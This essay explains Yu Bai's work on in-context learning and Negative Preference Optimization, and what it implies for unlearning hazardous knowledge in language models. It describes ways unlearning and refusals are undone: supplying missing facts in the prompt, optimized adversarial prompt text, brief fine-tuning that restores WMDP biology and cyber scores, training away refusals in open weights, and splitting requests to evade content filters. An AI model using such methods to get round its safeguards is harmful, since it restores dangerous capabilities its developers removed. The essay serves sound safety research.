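# What Yu Bai's work on in-context learning and unlearning implies for controlling what AI models know

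## Yu Bai's two lines of work and the question they raise

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get their abilities from training on enormous amounts of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts each next word well. The weights then usually stay fixed, and people steer the model by typing text, called a prompt. Researchers who work on in-context learning study how a model with fixed weights can pick up a new task from its prompt. Machine unlearning involves changing the weights, with the aim of making the model behave as if it had never learned certain material.

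Yu Bai, a machine-learning theorist, has co-written papers on both in-context learning and unlearning. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proved that a single transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, can run several standard statistical methods on the examples in its prompt and choose among them. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which Bai also co-wrote, introduced a training objective, or loss (the quantity that training minimizes), that makes a language model stop giving chosen answers without badly damaging its other abilities. Together, the results suggest that removing dangerous knowledge from a model may not make it safe, because the model may be able to pick that knowledge up again by reading. Neither paper draws this conclusion, which is an inference that needs testing against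 other people's experiments.

Bai finished a PhD at Stanford in 2019 and was at Salesforce AI Research when both papers came out. The csauthors bibliography page *Yu Bai* lists at least 52 papers between 2019 and 2025, many of them on the theory of reinforcement learning and games. Bai had probably left Salesforce by November 2024, because *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024), a study of odd attention patterns in transformers, labels Bai's contribution "Work done at Salesforce AI Research", the usual wording for a co-author who has since moved. A Yu Bai is listed among the reasoning-research contributors to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and again in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), alongside Song Mei, who co-wrote all three of the papers above. This is probably the same person, but the contributor lists give only names, and the computer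 science bibliography dblp numbers its Yu Bais up to at least 20. Bai's current post is unconfirmed. Yuntao Bai is a different person, an Anthropic researcher whom the LLMpeople directory entry *Yuntao Bai* credits with work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers). The two are easy to confuse because the 2024 unlearning paper cites Yuntao's work on that subject as "Bai et al., 2022".

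### Learning from the prompt

Ruiqi Zhang, joint first author of the unlearning paper, later wrote a Berkeley thesis on both topics and thanks Bai in it for technical guidance. The thesis, *Statistical and Optimization Principles for Understanding and Controlling Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026), gives an everyday example of in-context learning, the prompt "cat: chat, dog: chien, human: ?". The prompt doesn't mention translation or French, but a capable model works out the task from the two examples and answers with the French word for "human". Its weights don't change, so it has to work out the task again in a new conversation.

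The translation prompt is a slightly misleading example, though, because training already put French in the model's weights, and the two word pairs do little more than point to that skill. Bai and colleagues study a stricter case. The prompt contains n pairs, (x₁, y₁) up to (xₙ, yₙ), all drawn from one probability distribution, followed by a new input xₙ₊₁. The model must predict the missing yₙ₊₁. Each prompt may come from a different distribution. For instance, y might be a weighted sum of the numbers in x, with coefficients that change from one prompt to the next.

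The model cannot have learned the answer to such a prompt in training, because the coefficients are new. The weights supply a method, such as least squares (fitting the line that leaves the smallest squared errors), and the prompt supplies the facts. Most real use falls between this and the French example. A chemist who pastes a journal article into a chatbot relies on the weights for the chemistry needed to read it, and on the article for whatever is new in it. What unlearning can achieve depends heavily on how much of a dangerous subject can come from the prompt, like the coefficients, and how much comes from the weights, like the French.

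### What unlearning aims at

Zhang and colleagues define unlearning by dividing the training data D into two parts. The forget set F contains the examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set R contains everything else, so R = D \ F. The retrained model is what you would get by training from scratch on R alone. The aim of unlearning is to train the existing model a little further until it behaves like the retrained one. Retraining would meet this definition perfectly, but it takes far too much computation to repeat for every deletion request.

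Any method that takes less compute than retraining should meet two goals. The unlearned model should closely match the retrained model on the forget set, which Zhang and colleagues call forget quality, and it should stay as good as it was on everything else, which they call model utility. Meeting only one goal is easy. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question has, in a sense, forgotten the forget set, but it is useless. The older standard method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the forget set and tends to destroy utility quickly. Zhang and colleagues propose Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) to fix this problem. They also concede that the field has no consensus on how to measure forget quality or utility.

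Under this definition, unlearning should produce the model that would have existed if the forget set had never been in the training data. That model may still contain information from the forget set. Suppose a company wants one leaked memo removed, and forty news stories in the retain set quote from it. A model retrained without the memo would still be trained on those stories and could give the memo's main points, so a perfectly unlearned model should be able to give them too.

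### Deleting data and removing an ability

Whether that counts as a failure depends on why someone wanted the model to unlearn something. Zhang and colleagues start from three worries: models that repeat social security numbers from their training data, models that reproduce text from the Harry Potter novels, and biology assistants that help an attacker get past a bottleneck in making a weapon.

The social security numbers and the novels are specific pieces of data. Zhang and colleagues cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act as laws that require deletion at a user's request. The user can identify the records to delete, just as a publisher can identify a book. The forget set therefore exists before unlearning starts, and the retrained model is a sensible standard because retraining without that data would remove everything the request covered.

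The weapon case is different because the developer wants to remove an ability, and nobody can list all the documents that produced it. Skill at troubleshooting virology experiments comes from textbooks, methods sections, forum posts and a general competence at diagnosing problems. If the developer puts all of that into the forget set, the retrained model will also be useless for vaccine research. If the forget set contains only the openly alarming documents, the retrained model may be able to work out the rest from what remains. In either case, an unlearning method could match the retrained model exactly without establishing that the result is safe.

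*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) argues that unlearning cannot serve as a comprehensive solution for AI safety. It focuses particularly on dual-use knowledge, which can help both defenders and attackers, in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. It also raises concerns about the side effects of unlearning dangerous material and about tensions between unlearning and a model's existing safety mechanisms, and it notes that existing research has mostly focused on privacy and data removal.

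However, an attacker may be stuck on only a few steps, and a model that cannot help with those is safer even if it is still good at biology. If so, the developer doesn't need to remove an entire ability, and a short forget set might be enough. That depends on how few the crucial steps are and how cleanly they separate from ordinary science. These are empirical questions, and the answers could easily differ between pathogens and hacking.

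### Two benchmarks

Each purpose has its own standard test. TOFU, which Maini and colleagues built in 2024, consists of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. A model trains on all 200 and then has to unlearn 1, 5 or 10 percent of them (2, 10 or 20 authors), and the testers compare it with a model that never trained on those authors. Because the authors are fictitious, no other training data mentions them, so the forget set is complete and the comparison is clean. TOFU can't measure whether a method removes real knowledge that a model learned from thousands of overlapping documents, and a fictitious author's biography is very different from a dangerous skill.

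Li and colleagues introduced WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, also in 2024. Its multiple-choice questions serve as a proxy for hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge, so a lower score suggests that a model has less of that knowledge. But choosing the right option from a list is very different from helping someone rescue a failing experiment, which was the original worry. A low score also leaves it unclear whether the model has lost the knowledge or just doesn't produce it in that format. When OpenAI assessed the biological risk of its gpt-oss models, it included long-form questions and open-ended troubleshooting of laboratory protocols, which come closer to testing the ability itself.

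In their usual form, TOFU and WMDP test what a model can answer from memory, but not how it responds when given the missing text.

### Three places an answer can come from

A closed-book exam tests only the knowledge in a model's weights. The model can also draw on its prompt, which is everything it reads before answering, including the question, any documents the user pastes in, and any search results. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further to add new knowledge or restore old knowledge.

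OpenAI's gpt-oss models show all three in a single release. They are open-weight models, so anyone can download the weights and alter them. To limit what the weights contain, OpenAI filtered harmful content, in particular hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the training text. It then trained the models to search the web and open pages with a browsing tool, partly so that they could find information from after June 2024, when their training data ends. They can take in up to 131,072 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, about as much as a full-length book. The filter and the browser are compatible, but the filter only limits what is in the weights. A virology paper removed from the training data may still be on the web, where the models can find it.

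OpenAI warns that once the models' weights are released, determined attackers could fine-tune them to get around their refusals or to optimize directly for harm, and the company would have no way to add protections or revoke access. To simulate such an attack, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in two areas, biology and chemistry, and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even these versions did not reach the "High" capability threshold in the company's own risk framework in either area.

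That is good news about one model in August 2025. It is weaker evidence about filtering, because the test does not separate the effect of the filter from the ordinary limits of an open model of that time. OpenAI also found that, on most of the evaluations, at least one existing open model came close to the adversarially tuned model's scores without any tampering. A more capable model with the same filter might give a different result.

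A company that keeps its weights private is in a stronger position. Outsiders can't retrain the model unless the company sells them that service, and the company can watch for misuse and close accounts. But users can still supply information through the prompt, since a model that couldn't draw on what they gave it to read would be of little use to them.

Training objectives change a model's weights, and NPO is an attempt to design one that does this well for unlearning. Their control over how a model uses information in the prompt is harder to judge. Training can shape how a model responds to what it reads. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse requests for illicit advice, and such a refusal can apply whether the dangerous detail is in the weights or in a document the user supplies. But a model that refuses to use a text may still be able to use it, and someone who has the weights can train the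 refusal away. Which of these can a training objective control: what the weights contain at release, what the prompt adds, or what someone later trains into the model?

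## What a fixed model can learn from its prompt

How much a training objective can control depends on what a model can do with a prompt while its weights stay fixed. Bai and colleagues describe that ability precisely for one narrow case, prompts made of numerical examples. The setting comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022). That paper trained transformers from scratch on such prompts and found that they predicted unseen linear functions about as well as least squares does. It left open what procedure the models might be using.

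### Gradient descent inside the attention layers

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly measures the network's error and makes the small change to the weights that would reduce it fastest. Bai and colleagues prove that a transformer can, without changing its own weights, use this method to train a second, much smaller model that exists only while the transformer processes the prompt.

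Gradient descent can fit a rule of the form y = wx to a prompt with two examples, (1, 1) and (2, 2.2). It starts at w = 0 and uses a step size of 0.2 on the average of the halved squared errors. The first step moves w to 0.54, the second to 0.81 and the third to 0.945. Each step halves the distance to the least-squares answer, 1.08.

An attention layer can carry out one of these steps. It updates each position in the prompt by adding an average of information from all the positions. The gradient of a squared error is also an average, over the examples, of prediction error times x. So if every position holds its own x and y plus the current guess for w, a single layer can compute the gradient and use it to correct the guess. The attention scores in this construction can't be negative but errors can, so the layer uses separate attention heads (parallel copies of the same calculation) for positive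 and negative errors.

L steps therefore take L layers, and one more layer multiplies the final w by the new x to produce the prediction, for a total of L+1. For some losses, each layer can only approximate its step. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so any minimum is the lowest point), the guess after L steps is off by at most L times the error of a single step. For non-convex losses, the error can grow exponentially in L.

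The required depth is modest for well-behaved data. For ridge regression, a penalized version of least squares, each extra decimal digit of accuracy requires about the same number of additional layers. That number rises when the examples in the prompt determine some coefficients much more precisely than others. Bai and colleagues give related constructions for logistic regression, for Lasso (which favours rules that use only a few of the inputs) and for training a two-layer neural network.

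### Choosing a method from the data

A statistician also has to decide which method suits the data. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times w² to the squared errors, which pulls w towards zero. This helps when the data are noisy, because the fit chases the noise less, and it hurts when the data are clean. For the two examples above, the ridge answer is w = 5.4/(5 + λ). With λ = 0 that gives 1.08, and with λ = 1 it gives 0.90. (Bai and colleagues average the squared errors over the N examples, so their λ equals this one divided by N.)

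We can compare the two fits on one more example, (3, 3.2), held back from the fitting. The unpenalized fit predicts 3.24 and misses by 0.04. The penalized fit predicts 2.70 and misses by 0.50. The procedure therefore selects λ = 0 and predicts 4.32 for a new input of x = 4, where the penalized fit would predict 3.60. If the held-back example had been (3, 2.6), the misses would have been 0.64 and 0.10, and the procedure would have selected λ = 1. The procedure is the same in both cases, and which method it uses depends only on the data in the prompt.

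Bai and colleagues call this post-ICL validation (ICL is short for in-context learning) and construct a transformer that does it. The transformer fits K candidate models in parallel on part of the prompt. Three more layers score the candidates on the rest and output a blend of those whose validation error is close to the lowest. The blend is nearly as good as the best candidate if the validation scores are accurate, which takes more than one held-back example. For prompts drawn from a mixture of K noise levels, the upper bound on the gap from the best possible error shrinks with the cube root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes eight times as many examples.

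In pre-ICL testing, the transformer chooses an algorithm before fitting anything. If every y in the prompt is 0 or 1, the task is probably classification, so the transformer runs logistic regression. If the y values are spread out, it runs ordinary linear regression. One attention layer with six heads can do this check. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy problem, but the user never has to name the task.

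### What training actually produces

The researchers chose the weights in all of these constructions by hand. To see whether training leads to similar behaviour, Bai and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style transformer on prompts with up to 40 examples of a linear rule with 20 coefficients. The noise level was 0.1 in some prompts and 0.5 in others, with no label to identify which. With 40 examples, the best λ for ridge regression is 0.005 at the low noise level and 0.125 at the high one, so no single value suits both. The trained transformer came close to the lowest achievable error at both noise levels, and with 20 examples it beat ridge regression with any fixed λ. Transformers trained on only one noise level did well at that level and worse at the other.

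This is good evidence that one set of weights can adapt its method to the prompt. It is weaker evidence for the mechanism in the proofs, because a model could weigh different ridge fits without holding back any examples. Training fell short in one case in the same paper. A transformer that runs Lasso exists, but the one Bai and colleagues trained on sparse rules matched it only for some choices of penalty, and they had to add a training term that pushed its internal state towards the true coefficients.

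Pretraining has a guarantee too. The transformer with the lowest loss on n training prompts will do nearly as well on new prompts from the same distribution as the best transformer of its size, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. This assumes that the lowest-loss transformer has been found. Zhang points out in the Berkeley thesis that constructions of this kind don't show whether ordinary training finds them. Zhang proves that training does find the best solution for a single, simplified attention layer, but that solution is brittle when the inputs in the prompt follow a different distribution from those in training. Larger GPT-2-style models performed better under such shifts, although their errors spiked on prompts longer than those in training.

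The proofs also replace softmax, the function standard attention uses to turn scores into weights, with a simpler function called ReLU. This probably matters little, since the noise experiment used a standard architecture and still showed the adaptation.

One of Bai's follow-up papers, *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023), extends the theory to the harder task of choosing the next action from a prompt that records past actions and their rewards. It proves that transformers can approximate LinUCB, which picks the action whose reward could plausibly be highest, and Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one. It proves the same for UCB-VI in small environments with a finite list of states. With enough training data, the resulting models lose little reward compared with always acting optimally. However, they are trained by imitation,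 so a model trained to copy a poor algorithm will also choose poorly.

*How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting closer to how people use language models, where old knowledge helps with new tasks. In its prompts, y depends on x through a complicated function that stays fixed across all prompts, followed by a linear rule that changes every time. The trained transformers stored the fixed function in their weights, mostly in the lower layers, and learned the linear rule from the prompt, mostly in the upper layers. Guo and colleagues also took the upper layers out of one model and attached a thin new input layer to them, and these upper layers solved new linear problems almost optimally. So the part that learns from examples was largely separate from the part that stored the background knowledge, at least on synthetic data.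 If the same were true of a language model, unlearning could remove the background knowledge and leave the ability to learn from examples intact. The model would then have to learn the complicated function from the prompt as well, which should take far more than a few dozen examples.

### Reminders, facts and rules

A prompt can help an unlearned model in several easily confused ways. It may help the model recover knowledge that is still in the weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, shows that changing the prompt alone can recover supposedly forgotten answers. In that case, the unlearning method failed to remove the knowledge.

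A prompt may also supply new facts that the model only has to read and apply, like those in the chemist's pasted article. Or it may supply examples of a rule that the model has to infer, as with (1, 1) and (2, 2.2). Perfect unlearning does not by itself block either of these, because the prompt supplies the missing information.

Bai's theorems cover only the inference of rules from examples. Even that ability depends on the weights, so a developer could in principle remove it through training, though the model would then be much less useful.

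### The ununlearning argument

In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that in-context learning is a reason not to rely on unlearning for safety. They define ununlearning as using in-context learning to teach a model knowledge it has lost or never had. They set privacy aside and consider only developers who want to stop a model from doing something, such as helping to develop bioweapons.

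Their main example is a toy model with six features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and a big, striped thing that gallops is a zebra. Suppose the developer forbids tigers and unlearning removes the concept perfectly. The model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", because they are used for other things, including zebras. If a user then writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could remove "striped" as well, but the model would then lose the concept of a zebra too.

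The argument applies even to exact unlearning, which produces a model identical to the retrained one. The one-line definition of a tiger works on that model too, so a better unlearning algorithm wouldn't help. In a chemistry example from Shumailov and colleagues, a developer removes every use of the word "bomb", and a user then describes a substance with the relevant properties under another name. If the model retains enough knowledge of chemistry and reasons well, it may be able to derive a recipe.

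The logic holds, but the paper contains no experiments, and the tiger is an unusually easy case because the missing knowledge fits in one sentence and the user already has it. An attacker who could write out all the missing knowledge about a weapon, and understood it, would have little need for the model. The argument matters when the attacker lacks some of that knowledge or understanding. They might know what they want to make but need the model to derive the method, as in the bomb example, or they might have a technical paper that they need the model to explain. The risk then depends on how much can be derived from the model's remaining knowledge and how well the model reasons. Shumailov and colleagues note that models in 2024 could not perfectly solve every task from a description, but this limit offers less protection as models improve.

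They conclude that developers need content filtering, which checks what users ask and what the model answers. They don't expect filtering to catch everything either. A user can split a forbidden request into pieces that each look harmless, and an attacker can learn from a refusal which recipe is worth pursuing.

### When unlearning also blocks supplied text

Shumailov and colleagues add that imperfect unlearning can only make the problem worse. Experiments on real unlearning methods suggest the opposite, at least for simple facts. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) tested six methods on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, with 5 percent of the authors in the forget set. They asked each question twice, once on its own and once with the answer in the prompt. An exactly unlearned model should answer correctly only when the prompt contains the answer.

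The unlearned models often failed both. On Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, the six methods reduced performance with the supplied text by between 15.5% and 100%. NPO was among the methods that reduced it least, and RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activations on the forget set, was among those that reduced it most. In one example, the prompt included the statement that the author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi. The NPO model answered Tokyo, and the RMU model produced meaningless fragments.

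Peng and colleagues regard this as a defect. They are concerned with benign but protected material, such as a book chapter that a company must delete from its model but that a customer may lawfully paste into a prompt. They add a term to the unlearning objective that penalizes the model for departing from the original model's answers when a question comes with the relevant text. The table shows the effect on three methods. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

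| Model | Method | Answers from memory, before and after repair | Answers from supplied text, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | NPO | 0.19, 0.25 | 0.81, 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | RMU | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.00, 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | UNDIAL | 0.39, 0.38 | 0.82, 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | NPO | 0.14, 0.20 | 0.84, 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | RMU | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | UNDIAL | 0.38, 0.39 | 0.97, 0.98 |

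The repair restored nearly all of the models' use of supplied text. With NPO, the models also recalled slightly more of the forgotten material from memory. This increase was negligible for RMU, so a training objective can evidently control the use of supplied text and recall from memory almost independently.

A developer worried about weapons might want to keep the behaviour that Peng and colleagues repair, because a model that breaks down whenever someone pastes in a forbidden protocol would resist the simplest form of ununlearning. But relying on this would be risky. The supplied text in these tests usually repeated the forgotten answer and named the forgotten author, and nobody was trying to get around the damage. A user who replaced "Hina Ameen" with "the novelist" might get a normal answer, much as the user in the bomb example avoids the forbidden word. Peng and colleagues did show that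 RMU still failed on a paraphrase and on a version that required simple reasoning, but they illustrated this with one question about one author. Their models also had at most 8 billion parameters, and copying a birthplace out of a paragraph is much easier than learning a laboratory skill from one.

### What the theorems add to the argument

Shumailov and colleagues assume that language models learn in context. Bai and colleagues prove that in-context learning can be a general procedure, independent of the content it works on. The transformer in their ridge regression proof works for any coefficients within broad limits. A developer couldn't delete the rule y = 1.08x from its weights, because the rule was never there, and two examples in the prompt would be enough for the transformer to apply it. The selection results strengthen this point a little, since the user doesn't need to know which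 method suits the data. The point is an inference from the theorems, and it applies to trained models only as far as they behave like the constructed ones.

The theorems don't show that a language model can learn dangerous skills this way. Nobody has shown that troubleshooting a virology experiment resembles fitting 20 coefficients. The theorems also don't cover understanding written statements, which a pasted protocol requires, so evidence about pasted text has to come from tests on language models.

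The proofs by Bai and colleagues also don't show that unlearning must fail. They show that some transformers can learn from their prompts, which leaves open the possibility that others are useful in general but unable to learn about one forbidden topic. The RMU version of Gemma-2B-IT may be a crude example. It scored zero on questions about the forgotten authors even when the prompt contained the answers, while its score on material outside the forget set was 0.60, the highest of the three methods in the table. But TOFU normally includes no supplied text with those other questions, so we can't tell from the score whether RMU blocked one topic or damaged the model's general ability to use text in its prompt.

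## Negative Preference Optimization and how well its forgetting lasts

A developer who wants a model to lack some knowledge has to start by changing its weights, even though the model can also pick up knowledge from its prompt. Gradient ascent is the older way to change them, and how it fails is instructive.

### Why gradient ascent collapses

In ordinary training, updates shrink as the model improves, so the model stabilizes. In a simple classifier that gives the correct answer probability p, each training step raises that answer's score in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and only 0.01 when p is 0.99.

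Gradient ascent pushes the answer's score down as hard as ordinary training would push it up. The push is 0.5 when the answer's probability p is 0.5, 0.99 when p is 0.01, and about 1 as p falls further, so training keeps pushing at full strength after the model has forgotten the answer. The loss, log p, has no lower limit, so making the answer even less likely always reduces it further. The model uses the same weights for everything else it does, so its other abilities suffer.

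When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn 5 percent of the TOFU authors, the model's utility soon fell to zero and its output turned into gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Forget quality improved briefly and then fell too, since a model retrained without those authors would still write proper sentences. A developer could try to stop training at the right moment, which was the sixth step on the 1 percent task, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would predict it for other tasks.

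### From preference pairs to a single bad answer

NPO comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method for training models on people's choices between two answers to the same question. For each answer, DPO divides its probability under the current model by its probability under the original model. Call this ratio r_w for the preferred answer and r_l for the rejected one. The loss for one pair is

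−(1/β) log σ(β log r_w − β log r_l),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one.

A forget set contains only answers to reject. Zhang and colleagues therefore drop the r_w term, double what is left and write r for the remaining ratio:

L = −(2/β) log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) log(1 + r^β).

Training minimizes the average of L over the forget set. As r approaches zero, L approaches its lower limit of zero. Without the "1 +" inside the logarithm, the loss would again have no lower limit, and the method would be gradient ascent apart from a constant and a change of scale.

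The gradient of L points in the same direction as the gradient-ascent gradient for that answer, but with a weight of

W = 2r^β/(1 + r^β).

With β = 1, the weight W is 1 at the start, when r = 1, so NPO's updates are initially as strong as gradient ascent's. W falls to about 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as it was originally, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. A smaller β makes the weight fall more slowly. With β = 0.1, an answer at a hundredth of its original probability still has a weight of 0.77, and as β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

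The formula can make the push fade before the model has unlearned the key fact, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has 20 tokens and each becomes 20 percent less likely, r falls to about 0.012. With β = 1 the push is then nearly gone, although the one token that matters, such as the name of a birthplace, may still be almost as likely as before.

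### What the theorem proves

Zhang and colleagues prove that a logistic regression model, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into the probability of one of two answers, drifts more slowly under NPO than under gradient ascent. Its distance from where it started grows in proportion to the number of steps, t, under gradient ascent, but like log t under NPO. Taking ten times as many steps therefore makes the gradient-ascent distance about ten times as large, but once t is large, it adds only a roughly fixed amount to the NPO distance.

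The logarithm comes from the weight W. Once an answer is unlikely, W shrinks in proportion to r^β, so each further reduction in the answer's score takes more steps than the last.

The proof assumes that the forget set has no more examples than each example has input features. It also assumes that the examples are linearly independent and nearly perpendicular, so that a training update on one barely changes the model's predictions on the others. Finally, it assumes limits on the size of the inputs and starting weights, and a step size of at most 1 for NPO. Real text is far from perpendicular, because documents on one subject share most of their words and many of their facts.

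The theorem measures distance by how far the model's scores move on the forget set, so it gives no direct guarantee about the knowledge the developer wants to keep. Log t has no upper limit, so NPO also drifts forever. Experiments are needed to show whether it drifts slowly enough in a language model.

### Results on the fictitious authors

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, and the TOFU benchmark. TOFU measures forget quality as the p-value of a statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the unlearned model's scores on questions about the forgotten authors with the retrained model's scores. Zhang and colleagues count a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Such a value means that the test did not detect a difference between the two sets of scores, which doesn't show that the models are the same. The threshold is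 also easier to pass when the forget set is small. The 1 percent task has only 40 questions, and some older methods passed it.

On the 5 percent task, only versions of NPO passed. On the 10 percent task, only NPO with a retain loss passed and kept most of the model's utility. The retain loss is an added term that continues ordinary training on the retain set. The same combination was the only one to pass at 20 and 30 percent. At 50 percent, it failed with default settings, reaching a forget quality of about 0.001. Zhang and colleagues then raised the weight of the retain loss to 5 for the 50 percent task and to 12 for a 90 percent task. Both runs reached a forget quality above 0.05 and a utility above 0.55.

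This is a large improvement on methods that were already performing poorly at 10 percent. The retain weight needs some care to tune, though. On the 10 percent task, forget quality rose as the weight increased from 0 to 2, then fell as it increased to 5. To find the best weight, a developer has to measure forget quality, which requires the retrained model that unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary.

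In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) report a much worse outcome for utility, which NPO reduced from 0.76 to 0.11 in their test on the 5 percent task. This figure is hard to compare with the results above, which depended heavily on the retain loss, but their explanation is plausible. They say NPO lowers the score of every word in a listed answer, including "the" and "was born in", which the model needs elsewhere. Their fix lowers the scores of only the words that carry the unwanted fact and continues ordinary training on the rest of the answer. It kept most of the model's utility at a similar forget quality.

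### Fluent false answers

After unlearning with NPO and a retain loss, the model still answers questions about the forgotten authors fluently and in the usual form, but gets the facts wrong. Zhang and colleagues see this as a success, because a model that had never read about an author would also make something up. They consider constant replies of "I don't know" worse, especially since models trained to give them also started giving them to common-sense questions.

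A confident false answer about a made-up novelist's birthplace is harmless. If the subject is a pathogen, such an answer might waste an attacker's time, but it might also cause an accident or mislead a biosafety officer with a legitimate question. With a refusal, the user at least knows that the model won't help.

### What the loss measures

The NPO loss depends only on the probability the model gives each listed answer to its listed question, relative to the original model. It does not measure whether the model still answers a rephrased question, whether it still gives related facts from which someone could work out the answer, or how easily further training could bring the answer back. A model could reach a loss near zero and do badly on all three.

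NPO can still make a model forget more than the examples used in training, although nothing in the loss requires this. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues used GPT-4 to write questions and answers for NPO training from a collection of scientific papers. Accuracy on the separate biology questions in WMDP fell from 64.4 percent to 29.5 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

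Zhang and colleagues left harder tests, such as adversarial prompts, to future work. In a 2026 thesis, Zhang again evaluated NPO on a synthetic task and on TOFU. Łucki and colleagues did try adversarial prompts on NPO, and adding specially optimized text to the prompt brought accuracy on the biology questions back up to 46.0 percent without any change to the weights. The added text did not supply the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

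### Hidden or removed

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal as zero mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer. For example, if a model has to unlearn that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights after unlearning should be the same, apart from random variation, as they would have been if the true year were 1949.

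This standard is especially hard for NPO to meet. NPO lowers the probability of the true answer, so its update depends on which answer is true. Unless that update exactly cancels the effect of the original training, the weights still contain a trace of which answer was true.

To test whether unlearning removes facts, Deeb and Roger divide the forgotten facts into two groups that share as little information as possible. They train the unlearned model further on one group and then ask about the other. If it can answer those questions too, the further training can't have taught it the answers, so unlearning had only hidden them. They tested three methods, mostly on Llama 3 8B: RMU, training on random wrong answers, and gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set. They did not test NPO. For facts learned in the original training, the models unlearned with these methods all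 recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same further training.

The results were different for invented birthdays, which the researchers had added to the model by fine-tuning. Recovery was below 35 percent for two of the methods, though still high for RMU. This was only one dataset, but it matters for NPO because NPO's best results come from TOFU, whose fictitious authors are also added by fine-tuning. Forgetting may therefore look more durable on TOFU than it would for knowledge from pretraining.

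Deeb and Roger point out that their method needs facts that can't be inferred from one another, and that it can't test whether a model has lost a skill such as coding. Troubleshooting a laboratory protocol is probably more like coding than like recalling a list of dates, so the method may not be able to test for its loss either.

### Relearning tests on NPO itself

Three groups have tested NPO on WMDP, and each time much of the lost knowledge came back. Łucki and colleagues found that very brief further training raised accuracy on the biology questions from 29.5 percent to 47.4 percent. Longer training restored accuracy completely, even when the training material came from outside the forget set.

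Łucki and colleagues tried five ways of recovering the knowledge. They recovered less from the NPO model than from the RMU model with four of the methods, and less than from the model given ordinary refusal training with all five. But NPO also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 58.1 to 52.1 percent, while RMU lowered it by only one point.

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, varied the amount of further training on the same model, Zephyr-7B-beta. NPO had lowered accuracy on the biology questions to 26 percent. One pass over 20 examples from the forget set raised it to 43 percent, 40 examples raised it to 61 percent, and 60 examples raised it to 63 percent, close to the model's original accuracy. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, and 60 examples are unlikely to have taught the model the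 answers to most of them. More likely, they reversed whatever was keeping the model from using what it knew.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the most severe results in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They used Deeb and Roger's split of facts into two groups, a newer model (Llama-3.1-8B) and much longer further training. NPO reduced biology accuracy from 64.0 percent to 25.9, and further training raised it to 66.7. Cybersecurity accuracy fell from 57.6 percent to 23.9, then rose to 57.1. The biology score ended above its starting point, perhaps because the further training also gave the model practice with the question format. Either way, the results don't suggest that NPO had removed much.

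### Making the forgetting harder to undo

Fan and colleagues train the model so that the unlearning loss stays low even after the small change to its weights that would undo the most forgetting. This method is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which other researchers had developed to help models generalize. It favours weights surrounded by a flat region of low loss over weights where the loss is low but rises sharply nearby. To a first approximation, it adds a penalty proportional to the steepness of the loss. The size of the change allowed for in training has to be about right, because a very small one gives little protection and a large one interferes with the forgetting.

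With SAM, NPO's accuracy started at the same 26 percent and rose to 30, 50 and 55 percent after retraining on 20, 40 and 60 examples. Three passes over the same 20 examples brought it to 41 percent, against 63 percent without SAM. General knowledge fell slightly, from 44 to 42 percent on MMLU. SAM also protected the model against Fan and colleagues' adversarial prompts, which had considerably weakened plain NPO. SAM's benefit against light retraining is real, but it shrinks as the retraining gets heavier. After the longer training that Xiao and colleagues used, the accuracy of NPO with SAM returned to 61.9 percent in biology and 57.7 percent in cybersecurity.

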